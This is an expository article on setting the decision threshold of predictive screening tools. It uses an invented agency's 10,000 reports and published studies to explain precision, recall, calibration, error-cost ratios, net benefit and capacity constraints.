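# Setting the threshold of a predictive screening tool from agency capacity and the costs of errors

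## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A screening tool is a statistical model that scores cases to help staff decide which ones to act on. A case may be a report of child neglect, a tax return, a hospital patient or a household applying for a cash benefit. Statisticians fit the model to past cases whose outcome the agency knows. The model then gives each new case a score, which is either an estimated probability of the outcome or a rank derived from one. Such tools are common. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Schools use early-warning systems to find students who are likely to fail or drop out, and Austria developed a tool that profiles jobseekers and could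 help caseworkers decide who gets a place in an employment programme.

Staff make the final decision, with the tool's recommendation as advice. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. In a large pilot study that Liu and colleagues cite, caseworkers had access to a suggested employment programme for each jobseeker but mostly ignored the suggestions.

*Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) describes a mismatch between continuous risk scores and the discrete decisions that an organisation has to make. The recommendation threshold (the "threshold" for short) converts scores into recommendations. For a case with score s and a threshold t, the rule is to recommend action when s ≥ t. A case that scores exactly at the threshold counts as above it, a convention that Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) also follow in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models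 to support medical decisions*. Cases that reach the threshold are called flagged cases. An agency can lengthen or shorten the list of flagged cases by moving the threshold, without new data or refitting the model. The choice of threshold should reflect both the relative cost of the possible mistakes and the number of staff.

### An agency with 10,000 reports

Suppose an agency gets 10,000 reports a year of problems that may or may not be real. Staff can either investigate a report or leave it. A model sorts the reports into six bands by the estimated probability that the problem is real.

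| Estimated probability | Reports | True cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 |
| 40% | 300 | 120 |
| 25% | 800 | 200 |
| 15% | 1,200 | 180 |
| 4% | 3,500 | 140 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the outcome, here 800 in 10,000, or 8%. (The 25% band also holds 800 reports, but that is a coincidence.) The agency knows roughly how many reports in each band are real but not which ones. Of the 300 reports in the 40% band, 120 are real, and the model's scores do not distinguish them from the other 180.

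If the threshold is 25%, the tool flags the top three bands, a total of 1,300 reports. Of these, 440 are real and 860 are not. Each of the 860 is an error of inclusion, or false positive, which is a flagged case without the outcome. The other 8,700 reports fall below the threshold, and 360 of them are real. Each of those is an error of exclusion, or false negative, which is an unflagged case that had the outcome or went on to have it.

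The two errors often affect different people. In screening, an error of inclusion puts someone through a needless investigation and uses up staff time, while an error of exclusion leaves a person with a real problem and no help. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) contrast two other situations in *Fairness On The Ground*, a paper from Facebook. When a doctor decides on chemotherapy, both errors threaten the same patient. When a platform filters spam, a false positive mostly hurts the person whose post is removed, and a false negative hurts the readers who see the spam.

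Any threshold divides cases into four groups: true cases flagged, true cases missed, other cases flagged and other cases not flagged. At a threshold of 25%, these groups contain 440, 360, 860 and 8,340 cases. Three ratios summarise these counts.

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome: 440 / 1,300, or 33.8%.
- Recall is the share of all cases with the outcome that the tool flags: 440 / 800, or 55%.
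- Accuracy is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that the tool classifies correctly: (440 + 8,340) / 10,000, or 87.8%.

Accuracy can mislead when the outcome is rare. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about the 9,200 reports that are not real and wrong about the other 800, for an accuracy of 92%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* likewise warns that, in screening for rare conditions, a model that puts every patient in the majority class scores well but has no clinical value.

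In medicine, precision is called positive predictive value, recall is sensitivity and the base rate is prevalence. Anti-poverty programmes usually report "inclusion error" and "exclusion error" as percentages, but the denominator of inclusion error varies, so readers have to check it. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), which deals with Indonesia, divides the number of non-poor households selected by the number of all households selected, so its inclusion error equals 1 − precision. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) divides the same number by the number of all non-poor households. At the 25% threshold, the invented agency's inclusion error would be 66% by the first definition (860 / 1,300) and 9% by the second (860 / 9,200). Both define exclusion error as 1 − recall, which would be 45% for this agency.

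### Calibration

The example assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among cases scored at 20%, about 20% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to rank cases in the right order. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, for which clinicians often use a threshold of 10%. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change the ranking of patients or any measure that depends only on ranking. But no estimate could then exceed 1%, so a clinician applying the 10% threshold would decide against advanced surgery even for a woman who almost certainly has cancer.

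Two models that rank people almost equally well can flag very different numbers of them at the same threshold. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2 but overestimated their risk. At a threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham flagged 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 flagged 110.

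Some scores are not meant to be probabilities. The Epic Sepsis Model, which a large share of US hospitals run inside their electronic records, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its second version produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not an absolute probability (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). For scores like this, Bakalar and colleagues distinguish the decision threshold, which is the cut-off on the score's own scale, from the implied threshold, which is the share of true cases among cases that score right at that cut-off. With a calibrated score the two are equal, so at a threshold of 25%, a quarter of the cases scoring right at the cut-off are true cases. If the score is not calibrated, someone has to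 estimate the implied threshold from outcomes.

### What changes as the threshold falls

Lower the agency's threshold one band at a time, and the results are these:

| Threshold | Flagged | True cases flagged | Errors of inclusion | Errors of exclusion | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 680 | 60% | 15% |
| 40% | 500 | 240 | 260 | 560 | 48% | 30% |
| 25% | 1,300 | 440 | 860 | 360 | 33.8% | 55% |
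| 15% | 2,500 | 620 | 1,880 | 180 | 24.8% | 77.5% |
| 4% | 6,000 | 760 | 5,240 | 40 | 12.7% | 95% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 800 | 9,200 | 0 | 8% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold either raises recall or leaves it unchanged. The denominator is the 800 true cases at every threshold. A lower threshold keeps every report already on the list and adds more, so the numerator cannot shrink.

Lowering the threshold changes both the numerator and the denominator of precision. The new precision is a weighted average of the old precision and the rate of real reports in the newly added band. For example, when the threshold drops from 40% to 25%, 800 reports, 25% of them real, join a list of 500 with a precision of 48%, and the new precision is (240 + 200) / 1,300 = 33.8%. Precision falls as long as each new band has a lower rate than the list it joins, but it falls more slowly than the rate in the new bands. At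 the 4% threshold, the list has a precision of 12.7%, although only 4% of the reports in the last band added are real. In the bottom row, where everyone is on the list, precision equals the base rate.

Lowering the threshold does not always reduce precision. Suppose the model had misjudged the second band, and 210 of its 300 reports were real instead of 120. Lowering the threshold from 60% to 40% would then raise precision from 60% to 66%. Scharwächter and Müller (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Sequences*, found such reversals in a detector meant to identify earthquakes from the daily number of German tweets mentioning them. As they changed the threshold, recall moved in one direction but precision did not. Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, prove that precision never falls as the threshold rises if and only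 if, at every threshold, the cases above it contain at least as large a share of true cases as the cases right at it. A calibrated score always meets this condition. Many uncalibrated scores do too, because the condition only requires that higher scores correspond roughly to higher shares of true cases.

Lowering a tool's threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026) tests a model that predicts failure in a computing course. At a threshold of 0.65, its recall is 0.81 and its precision about 0.70. Recall and precision are 0.87 and 0.59 at a threshold of 0.5, and about 0.92 and 0.50 at 0.4. The direction is easy to get wrong. An earlier passage in the same paper suggests that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 might increase recall, which a higher threshold can never do.

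### The identity that ties the four quantities together

Precision, recall, the base rate and the share of cases flagged are not free to vary independently. There are two ways to count the true cases that a tool flags. One starts from the flagged cases and takes the fraction that are real: flagged × precision. The other starts from all the true cases and takes the fraction that the tool catches: true cases × recall. Both give the same number, so

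flagged × precision = true cases × recall.

Divide both sides by the total number of cases, and the counts turn into shares:

share flagged × precision = base rate × recall.

At the 25% threshold the left side is 0.13 × 0.338 and the right side is 0.08 × 0.55. Both equal 0.044, the 440 flagged true cases as a fraction of 10,000. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, writes the same relation as precision = recall × prevalence / bias, where "bias" means the share flagged, not prejudice. Powers also points out that a designer can change the share flagged by moving the threshold but cannot change the base rate, which belongs to the population. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, derive the relation from a single curve, the true cases found as the list grows. Dividing that curve by the base rate gives recall, and dividing it by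 the share flagged gives precision.

Accuracy follows from the same terms. The errors of exclusion make up a share of base rate × (1 − recall), and the errors of inclusion a share of share flagged − base rate × recall. Subtract both from 1:

accuracy = 1 − base rate − share flagged + 2 × base rate × recall.

At the 25% threshold this is 1 − 0.08 − 0.13 + 0.088, or 87.8% again.

The identity sets limits that hold however good the model is. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so precision cannot exceed the base rate divided by the share flagged. If the agency flags 2,500 reports, a quarter of the total, even a perfect model would have a precision of 0.08 / 0.25, or 32%, compared with the current model's 24.8%. Precision cannot exceed 100% either, so an agency that flags 200 reports cannot catch more than 200 of the 800 true cases. If the share flagged equals the base rate, precision and recall are equal.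 For example, an agency that flagged 800 reports, taking the top two bands and 300 reports at random from the third, would expect to find 240 + 75 = 315 true cases, giving a precision and recall of 39.4%.

Precision divided by the base rate equals recall divided by the share of people flagged, so readers can work out this ratio even when a study reports neither precision nor the base rate. According to an evaluation that Liu and colleagues cite, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model produced alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. Its recall was therefore 33%, and its precision was 0.33 / 0.18, or about 1.8, times the base rate. So a patient with an alert was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient, whatever the base rate was.

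Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the second version at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each to give a recall of 60%. The last column below is calculated from the identity, not taken from their results.

| Health system | Threshold score | Base rate | Precision | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
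| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | about 19% |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | about 15% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | about 8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | about 5% |

Reaching the same recall required a threshold score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, although each site had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. Precision also depends on more than the base rate. Sepsis was almost twice as common in Oregon as at Emory, but precision was nearly equal because the model was better at separating patients with sepsis from those without it at Emory, where it reached 60% recall with a much shorter list of flagged patients.

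All four quantities must be calculated using the same unit, such as a hospitalisation or a single prediction. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations at a threshold score of 25. When they counted each hospitalisation as one case, the base rate was 3.3%, recall was 62% and precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead counted each prediction during a stay as a separate case and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, precision was about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

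## The threshold that error costs imply, and the one accuracy implies

Precision and recall alone do not determine which threshold an agency should use. If the invented agency lowers its threshold from 25% to 15%, staff find 180 more real problems but carry out 1,020 more needless investigations. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how bad it is to miss a real problem, compared with investigating a report that turns out to be nothing. The cost ratio, r, is the number of errors of inclusion that the agency judges to be as bad as one error of exclusion. The costs need not be in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness.

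### Deriving the cost threshold

Take a single report that has a probability p of being real. If staff leave it alone, they make an error of exclusion with probability p. If they investigate it, they make an error of inclusion with probability 1 − p. Investigating is the better choice on average when leaving the report has at least as high an expected cost:

p × cost of exclusion ≥ (1 − p) × cost of inclusion.

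Dividing both sides by the cost of inclusion leaves only the ratio of the two costs:

p × r ≥ 1 − p.

Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + r) ≥ 1, so the tool should flag the report when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + r).

The right-hand side is the cost threshold, t. If the two errors are equally bad, r is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a missed problem is 99 times as bad as a needless investigation, r is 99 and the threshold is 0.01. When a false alarm is the worse error, r is below 1 and the threshold is above 0.5. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of a spam filter whose owners decide that removing a legitimate post is ten times as bad as letting spam through, which makes r 0.1 and the threshold 0.91.

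The rule comes from medicine. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit Pauker and Kassirer with first deriving it, in 1975, and note that Elkan derived the same threshold for machine learning in 2001. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of a diagnostic test, which gives a doctor two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one and treats without testing above the upper one. Between them, the test is worth its risks. An agency that can make a cheap check, such as a phone call, before a full investigation faces a similar choice.

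The formula does not include the base rate. Bakalar and colleagues illustrate this with invented patients, of whom 26% of the women and 22% of the men have cancer. If an untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, the doctor should treat everyone whose risk is above 20%, whether man or woman. This policy misses 43% of men with cancer but only 22% of women with cancer, because a larger share of the men's cancers are in the low-risk categories. Treating more men or fewer women could equalise the two rates, but it would make at least one group worse off and neither better off.

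### Adding up the costs

With r = 5, the cost threshold is 1/6, or 0.167, so the agency should flag the top three bands, a total of 1,300 reports. With r = 9, the threshold is 0.10, and the agency should also flag the fourth band, bringing the total to 2,500. The agency can check this by counting each needless investigation as 1 and each missed problem as r, then comparing the total cost of every possible list.

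| Threshold | Flagged | Errors of inclusion | Errors of exclusion | Total cost, r = 5 | Total cost, r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 800 | 4,000 | 7,200 |
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 680 | 3,480 | 6,200 |
| 40% | 500 | 260 | 560 | 3,060 | 5,300 |
| 25% | 1,300 | 860 | 360 | **2,660** | 4,100 |
| 15% | 2,500 | 1,880 | 180 | 2,780 | **3,500** |
| 4% | 6,000 | 5,240 | 40 | 5,440 | 5,600 |
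| 1% | 10,000 | 9,200 | 0 | 9,200 | 9,200 |

In both columns, the total is lowest at the threshold the formula gives. The thresholds differ because of the 15% band. Flagging that band adds 1,020 needless investigations and prevents 180 missed problems. At r = 5, those 180 missed problems count as much as 900 needless investigations, which is less than the 1,020 added. At r = 9, they count as much as 1,620, so flagging the band lowers the total. The break-even ratio is 1,020 / 180, or about 5.7. The same calculation gives 3 for the 25% band and 24 for the 4% band. So any ratio between 3 and 5.7 leads to the list of 1,300, and any ratio between 5.7 and 24 leads to the list of 2,500.

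### What belongs in the ratio

The cost of an error is the difference in outcome between the wrong action and the right action on the same case. Elkan uses a published cost table for a German credit dataset to show how easily people lose track of this. The table assigns a bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. But refusing any applicant leaves the bank's money unchanged, so the 1 is profit the bank never made, while the 5 is money it lost.

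If the bank lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each, it ends up 4 worse off. If it lends to four good customers instead, it ends up 4 better off, a gap of 8. The table gives costs of 6 and 0, a gap of 6. The threshold is still correct because the table has the right difference between lending and refusing for each type of applicant (5 for the bad ones and 1 for the good ones), so the bank should still refuse anyone whose risk of default is at least 1/6. But the totals are wrong, and they could mislead a bank that used them to decide whether a model was worth buying.

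The ratio can also vary from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a card company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, which annoys the customer. It loses the full amount of any fraud it approves and earns 2% on any legitimate purchase it approves. On a $100 purchase, refusing a fraud is $120 better than approving it, and refusing a legitimate purchase is $22 worse. That makes r about 5.5 and the threshold 15.5%. On a $1,000 purchase the differences are $1,020 and $40, and the threshold falls to 3.8%.

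An agency also has to allow for investigations that do no good. Suppose r = 9, but staff manage to help in only half of the real cases they investigate. Flagging a real case then avoids the harm half the time, so the left side of the inequality becomes p × 0.5 × 9, which is equivalent to r = 4.5. The threshold is therefore 1 / 5.5, or 0.18, and the agency should flag 1,300 reports, down from 2,500. The shorter list also has the lower total cost. If every real problem that persists costs 9, whether staff missed it or investigated it without helping, the list of 1,300 costs 860 + 9 × (360 + 220) = 6,080, and the list of 2,500 costs 1,880 + 9 × (180 + 310) = 6,290.

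Suppose that investigating a real case succeeds half the time, with a benefit of 9, and that a failed investigation does as much harm as a needless one, a harm of 1. The average gain from flagging a real case is then 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4, and the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends Pauker and Kassirer's threshold to treatments that sometimes fail. An agency therefore has reason to raise its threshold when the services available after an investigation are cut, even if the model and the seriousness of the problems stay the same.

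### Accuracy, F1 and Youden's index

Many developers choose a threshold without mentioning costs, by maximising a measure of performance. Accuracy is one such measure. Another is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × true cases flagged / (cases flagged + all true cases).

Youden's index, common in medicine, is recall minus the share flagged among cases without the outcome. The three measures for the invented agency are as follows.

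| Threshold | Flagged | Accuracy | F1 | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 92.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 200 | **92.4%** | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 40% | 500 | 91.8% | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 1,300 | 87.8% | **0.42** | 0.46 |
| 15% | 2,500 | 79.4% | 0.38 | **0.57** |
| 4% | 6,000 | 47.2% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8.0% | 0.15 | 0 |

Yan (2018) proves that, for a very broad class of performance measures, the best possible classifier applies a threshold to the probability of the outcome. Maximising such a measure therefore means adopting a threshold, which corresponds to a cost ratio.

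Accuracy counts every error the same, so the cost ratio is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. At that threshold, the agency flags 200 reports and finds 15% of the real problems. Its accuracy is 92.4%, barely higher than the 92.0% it would have by flagging nobody. If a missed problem is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the most accurate list has a total cost of 6,200, compared with 3,500 for the lowest-cost list.

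Maximising accuracy works especially badly when the outcome is rare. A forecast of homicides among people on probation in Philadelphia would have been useless if its designers had maximised accuracy. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained models to detect past misuse of prescription opioids from US survey data, in which 11.7% of respondents reported it. At the default threshold of 0.5, one model was 86.7% accurate but missed 61.5% of the people who had misused opioids. Flagging nobody would have been 88.3% accurate. According to Dominitz and Manski, the 0.5 threshold is a convention that makes sense only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad and the model is correct.

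Maximising F1 gives the list of 1,300. Adding another band to the list adds twice the band's true cases to the numerator of F1 and all its cases to the denominator, so F1 rises only if twice the band's share of true cases is greater than the F1 so far. The best threshold is therefore half of the highest F1 that the model can reach. Here it is 0.419 / 2, or 0.21, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 3.8. This is a strange way to arrive at a ratio, since it depends on the quality of the model. A perfect model has an F1 of 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5 and a ratio of 1. A poor model whose F1 never exceeds 0.1 gives a ratio of 19. Yet missing a real problem is just as serious when an agency has a better model. Washton and Toma trained their models with a missed case weighted three times as heavily as a false alarm, but then tuned the threshold of one of them to maximise F1, which implies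 its own cost ratio.

Youden's index is highest for the list of 2,500. Adding a band raises the index when the band contains a larger fraction of all the true cases than of all the other cases, which happens when its rate of true cases is above the base rate. Maximising the index therefore implies a threshold equal to the base rate, 8%, and a cost ratio of 9,200 / 800, or 11.5. If 1% of reports were real, it would imply a ratio of 99. Either ratio may happen to match an agency's view of the costs, but how rare a problem is does not determine how much harm it does.

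### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit is a measure that takes the agency's own cost ratio as an input. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, define it as the share of all cases that are true and flagged, minus a weighted share of the cases that are false and flagged:

net benefit = true cases flagged / all cases − (errors of inclusion / all cases) × t / (1 − t).

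The weight t / (1 − t) equals 1/r, so at r = 9 each needless investigation cancels out one ninth of a real problem found. The list of 2,500 therefore has a net benefit of 620 − 1,880 / 9 = 411 per 10,000 reports, the same as a list that finds 411 real problems with no needless investigations. A perfect model would have a net benefit of 800. Total cost is r × (800 − net benefit), or 3,500 for this list, so the list with the highest net benefit always has the lowest total cost.

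A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, to show for which cost ratios a tool is worth using. It also shows the net benefit of flagging everyone and of flagging nobody, which is always zero. These are some points on the invented agency's curve, per 10,000 reports:

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Flagged by the tool | Net benefit of the tool | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
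| 2% | 49 | 6,000 | 653 | 612 |
| 5% | 19 | 2,500 | 521 | 316 |
| 10% | 9 | 2,500 | 411 | −222 |
| 16.7% | 5 | 1,300 | 268 | −1,040 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 500 | 129 | −3,143 |
| 50% | 1 | 200 | 40 | −8,400 |

The tool is most useful at thresholds between 2% and 50%. At 2% it is only slightly better than investigating every report, and at 50% it is only slightly better than investigating none.

Rousson and Zumbrunn drew such curves for two models of death from coronary heart disease within 30 years, using 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, of whom 1,403 died of it. A model based on cholesterol alone was better than treating everyone or nobody at thresholds of about 15% to 35%. Adding sex, age, body mass index and blood pressure extended the range to about 50%. They then fixed the fuller model's cut-off at 0.306, the value that maximised Youden's index, and calculated the net benefit for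 clinicians whose thresholds differed. It quickly fell below that of treating everyone or nobody as the clinician's threshold moved away from 0.306. At the invented agency, the list of 2,500 also maximises Youden's index, but if the agency's own threshold is 30%, the list has a net benefit of −186, so the agency would do better without the tool.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule p ≥ 1 / (1 + r) is correct only if the model is calibrated. Suppose r = 5 and the model overstates the risk, scoring the 15% band at 30%. The tool then flags 2,500 reports, and the total cost rises from 2,660 to 2,780. If the model instead halves every probability, the 25% band scores 12.5%, so the tool flags only 500 reports and the total cost is 3,060. Staff can also misread a score as a probability when it is not one, as child-protection staff in Illinois did.

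Elkan reports that naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that treat each piece of information as independent of the others, usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank cases correctly. The remedy is to use data to find the score that corresponds to the desired probability, and to put the cut-off there. To estimate the rate of true cases right at a cut-off, Bakalar and colleagues fit a line to the outcomes of cases on both sides, giving more weight to cases near the cut-off, and take the line's value there. Averaging the outcomes of cases that score close to the cut-off gives too low a figure when the outcome is rare, because most of those cases score below it.

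Developers can also cause miscalibration by deliberately balancing the training data. When true cases are rare, they often duplicate some of them or discard some of the other cases, and the resulting model overestimates risk in the real population. Elkan's correction multiplies the model's odds, p / (1 − p), by the odds of the real base rate and divides the result by the odds of the base rate in the training data. It assumes that balancing changed the proportion of true cases but not the characteristics of either group. If the invented agency's model had learned from data that were half true cases, a score of 50% would mean a probability of 8%. A cut-off of 50% would then be the same as Youden's threshold, with its cost ratio of 11.5, and an agency that wanted a threshold of 10% would need a cut-off of 56% on the model's scale. Elkan recommends leaving the training data alone and applying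 the costs afterwards.

Dominitz and Manski ask what to do when the model has the wrong form, so that its probabilities stay wrong however much data it has. They measure performance by regret, the probability of a wrong decision times the welfare lost through it. Maximum regret is the highest regret across the situations the decision-maker considers possible. In their calculations, a clinician chooses between monitoring and aggressive treatment for four equally large groups of patients, on a welfare scale from 0 to 1. When the two errors are equally bad, their costs imply a threshold of 0.5, and a correct model with that threshold has a maximum regret of zero, given unlimited data. With a threshold of 0.9, the same model's maximum regret is 0.40, not much better than the 0.50 for deciding with no data.

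When a model had the wrong form, the cost threshold was not always the best one. A straight-line model had a maximum regret of 0.34 at the cost threshold of 0.5, and 0.30 at 0.3 or 0.7. The maximum regret of a logistic model, which fits an S-shaped curve, fell from 0.31 to 0.26 when the threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.6. But these figures are worst cases across every possible pattern of risk. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that risk never falls from one group to the next, maximum regret at the cost threshold was 0.08 for the straight-line model and 0.05 for the logistic model, and moving the threshold did not help. So an agency that has a reasonable model and has checked its calibration has little reason to abandon the cost threshold.

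Ignoring differences in costs did more damage. When the right threshold ranged from 0.1 for one group to 0.9 for another, even a correct model with one threshold for everyone had a maximum regret of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for choosing without any data.

### Where the ratio comes from

An analyst can ask decision-makers directly how many needless investigations they would accept to find one more real problem, which gives the ratio r. Another way is to ask how likely a problem must be before they would act, and convert that probability, t, with r = (1 − t) / t. Someone who would act at 10% has a ratio of 9. Asking both questions is a useful check, because few decision-makers will have thought in these terms before. A third approach is to show them how many needless investigations each extension of the list adds per additional real problem found, and ask where they would stop. For the invented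 agency, going from 500 to 1,300 reports adds 3 needless investigations per additional real problem, going on to 2,500 adds 5.7, and going on to 6,000 adds 24.

Swing weighting, which Washton and Toma include in their framework for medical models, is a more formal method. Experts imagine every aspect of an outcome at its worst, say which one they would improve first, and then rate the value of improving each of the others against it. Dominitz and Manski mention another, discrete-choice experiments, in which health economists infer the value of health states from people's choices between described alternatives. None of these methods can establish a correct ratio, and Rousson and Zumbrunn expect the ratio to vary from clinician to clinician and from patient to patient.

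Analysts can also work backwards from an existing threshold to the ratio of error costs it implies. The ratio is (1 − p) / p, where p is the rate of true cases right at the threshold, not the precision of the whole list. The invented agency's list of 1,300 has a precision of 33.8%, which would wrongly give a ratio of about 2. The least risky band on the list has a rate of 25%, which gives 3, and the next band, which the agency left out, gives 5.7. The implied ratio is therefore between 3 and 5.7.

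Bakalar and colleagues infer the costs of errors from the thresholds of a hypothetical hospital that treats women in the two highest risk categories and men in the three highest. The cancer rates at these thresholds are 25% for women and 16% for men, so the hospital acts as if a missed cancer were 3 times as bad as needless treatment for a woman and 5 times as bad for a man. That could be a considered decision, or the hospital could be overestimating men's risk. Real guidelines can be just as hard to interpret. US guidelines recommend some form of preventive treatment for women whose five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of this figure in the documentation, and think it odd that it does not vary with age or other illnesses. It implies that failing to treat a woman who would develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who would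 not. But we can learn little about anyone's values from such a ratio if a staff shortage determined the threshold.

If nobody can agree on a ratio, developers can publish results for several. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) does this for kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Organisations that recover kidneys offer each one to patients in order of priority, and nearly 30% of recovered kidneys are never transplanted, largely because they are hard to place this way. A tool could flag the hard-to-place kidneys so that staff can offer them out of sequence, passing over patients higher on the list. An error of exclusion leaves a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence, where it may never be transplanted, and an error of inclusion passes over waiting patients for a kidney that someone would soon have accepted.

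Pollack and colleagues chose seven cost ratios in advance, ranging from 10 down to one ninth in the terms used here. They calibrated their models and calculated each threshold from the formula, without tuning. Their main results use a ratio of 2, so the tool flags a kidney when the chance that nobody accepts it within the first 100 offers is above one third. Among test kidneys outside the lowest-quality group, their best model flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 that were hard to place (67% recall) and 1,870 of the 13,612 that were not, for a precision of 64%. They also built a version from simpler rules that made a recommendation only when the whole 99% confidence interval for the probability was on one side of the threshold, which left 6.5% of kidneys for individual review.

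Fixing the grid in advance prevents researchers from reporting only the ratios that make their model look good. It does not show that 2 is the right ratio for kidneys, and Pollack and colleagues leave to future work how to elicit a ratio from clinicians.

### Harms to different people

Some people will object to setting a threshold from error costs at all, on the grounds that the two errors do different harms to different people and these harms can't be measured on a common scale. One could also object that nobody is entitled to trade one person's harm for another's.

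The usual reply is that any threshold trades missed problems against needless investigations anyway. An agency that flags 1,300 reports has accepted 600 needless investigations to find the 200 real problems in the 25% band, and has declined 1,020 more to find the 180 in the band below. It acts as if one missed problem were as bad as 3 to 5.7 needless investigations, even if no one there has said so. Leaving the threshold at a default of 0.5 is also a choice, and it implies a ratio of 1. The ratio need not measure harm objectively. Bakalar and colleagues treat it as a statement of priorities, since an umbrella maker can reasonably give priority to keeping people dry even though cancer is worse than getting wet.

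This reply is right about behaviour, but it does not show that officials choose a threshold because of a ratio. They might believe that the state should never investigate a family unless the chance of a real problem is at least 20%, however many cases this misses. That principle is coherent and implies a ratio of 4, but the ratio is not the reason for it. Using a single ratio also means treating the thousandth needless investigation as exactly as bad as the first, which may be wrong if a community loses trust in the agency. People who hold such views can still use the table of lists and trade-offs to see what harm follows from their principle and who bears it.

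Panel members may also disagree less than they expect, since any ratio from 6 to 23 would lead them to choose the invented agency's list of 2,500.

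## The threshold when investigators are limited

At a cost ratio of 9, the invented agency should investigate all 2,500 reports whose probability is at least 10%. Suppose its staff can complete only 1,300 investigations a year. Assume for now that every investigation takes the same staff time, and that the cost of a needless one is the distress and disruption to the household, not staff pay.

### The higher of two thresholds

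The net gain from investigating a report is the difference between the two expected losses that the cost threshold balances. In units of one needless investigation,

gain = p × r − (1 − p) = (1 + r) × p − 1.

With r = 9, the gain is 10p − 1. That is 5 for a report in the 60% band, 3 at 40%, 1.5 at 25%, 0.5 at 15% and −0.6 at 4%. The gain is zero at the cost threshold of 10%.

Suppose a list of K reports includes one from the 15% band and omits one from the 25% band. Swapping them raises the total gain by 1 without changing the list's length. The agency can keep swapping until no report off the list has a higher probability than a report on it, so the best list of exactly K reports is the K with the highest scores. This is true for any cost ratio, because the gain always rises with p. People who disagree about the ratio can still agree on the order in which to investigate.

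They may disagree about where to stop. Each added report reduces the total cost only while its gain is positive, which means only above the cost threshold. The agency should work down the ranking until it has K reports or reaches the cost threshold, whichever happens first. The capacity threshold is the threshold at which the flagged cases just fill the available capacity, so

final threshold = the higher of the cost threshold and the capacity threshold.

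With K = 1,300, the invented agency's threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Recall falls from 77.5% to 55%, precision rises from 24.8% to 33.8%, and the total cost rises from 3,500 to 4,100.

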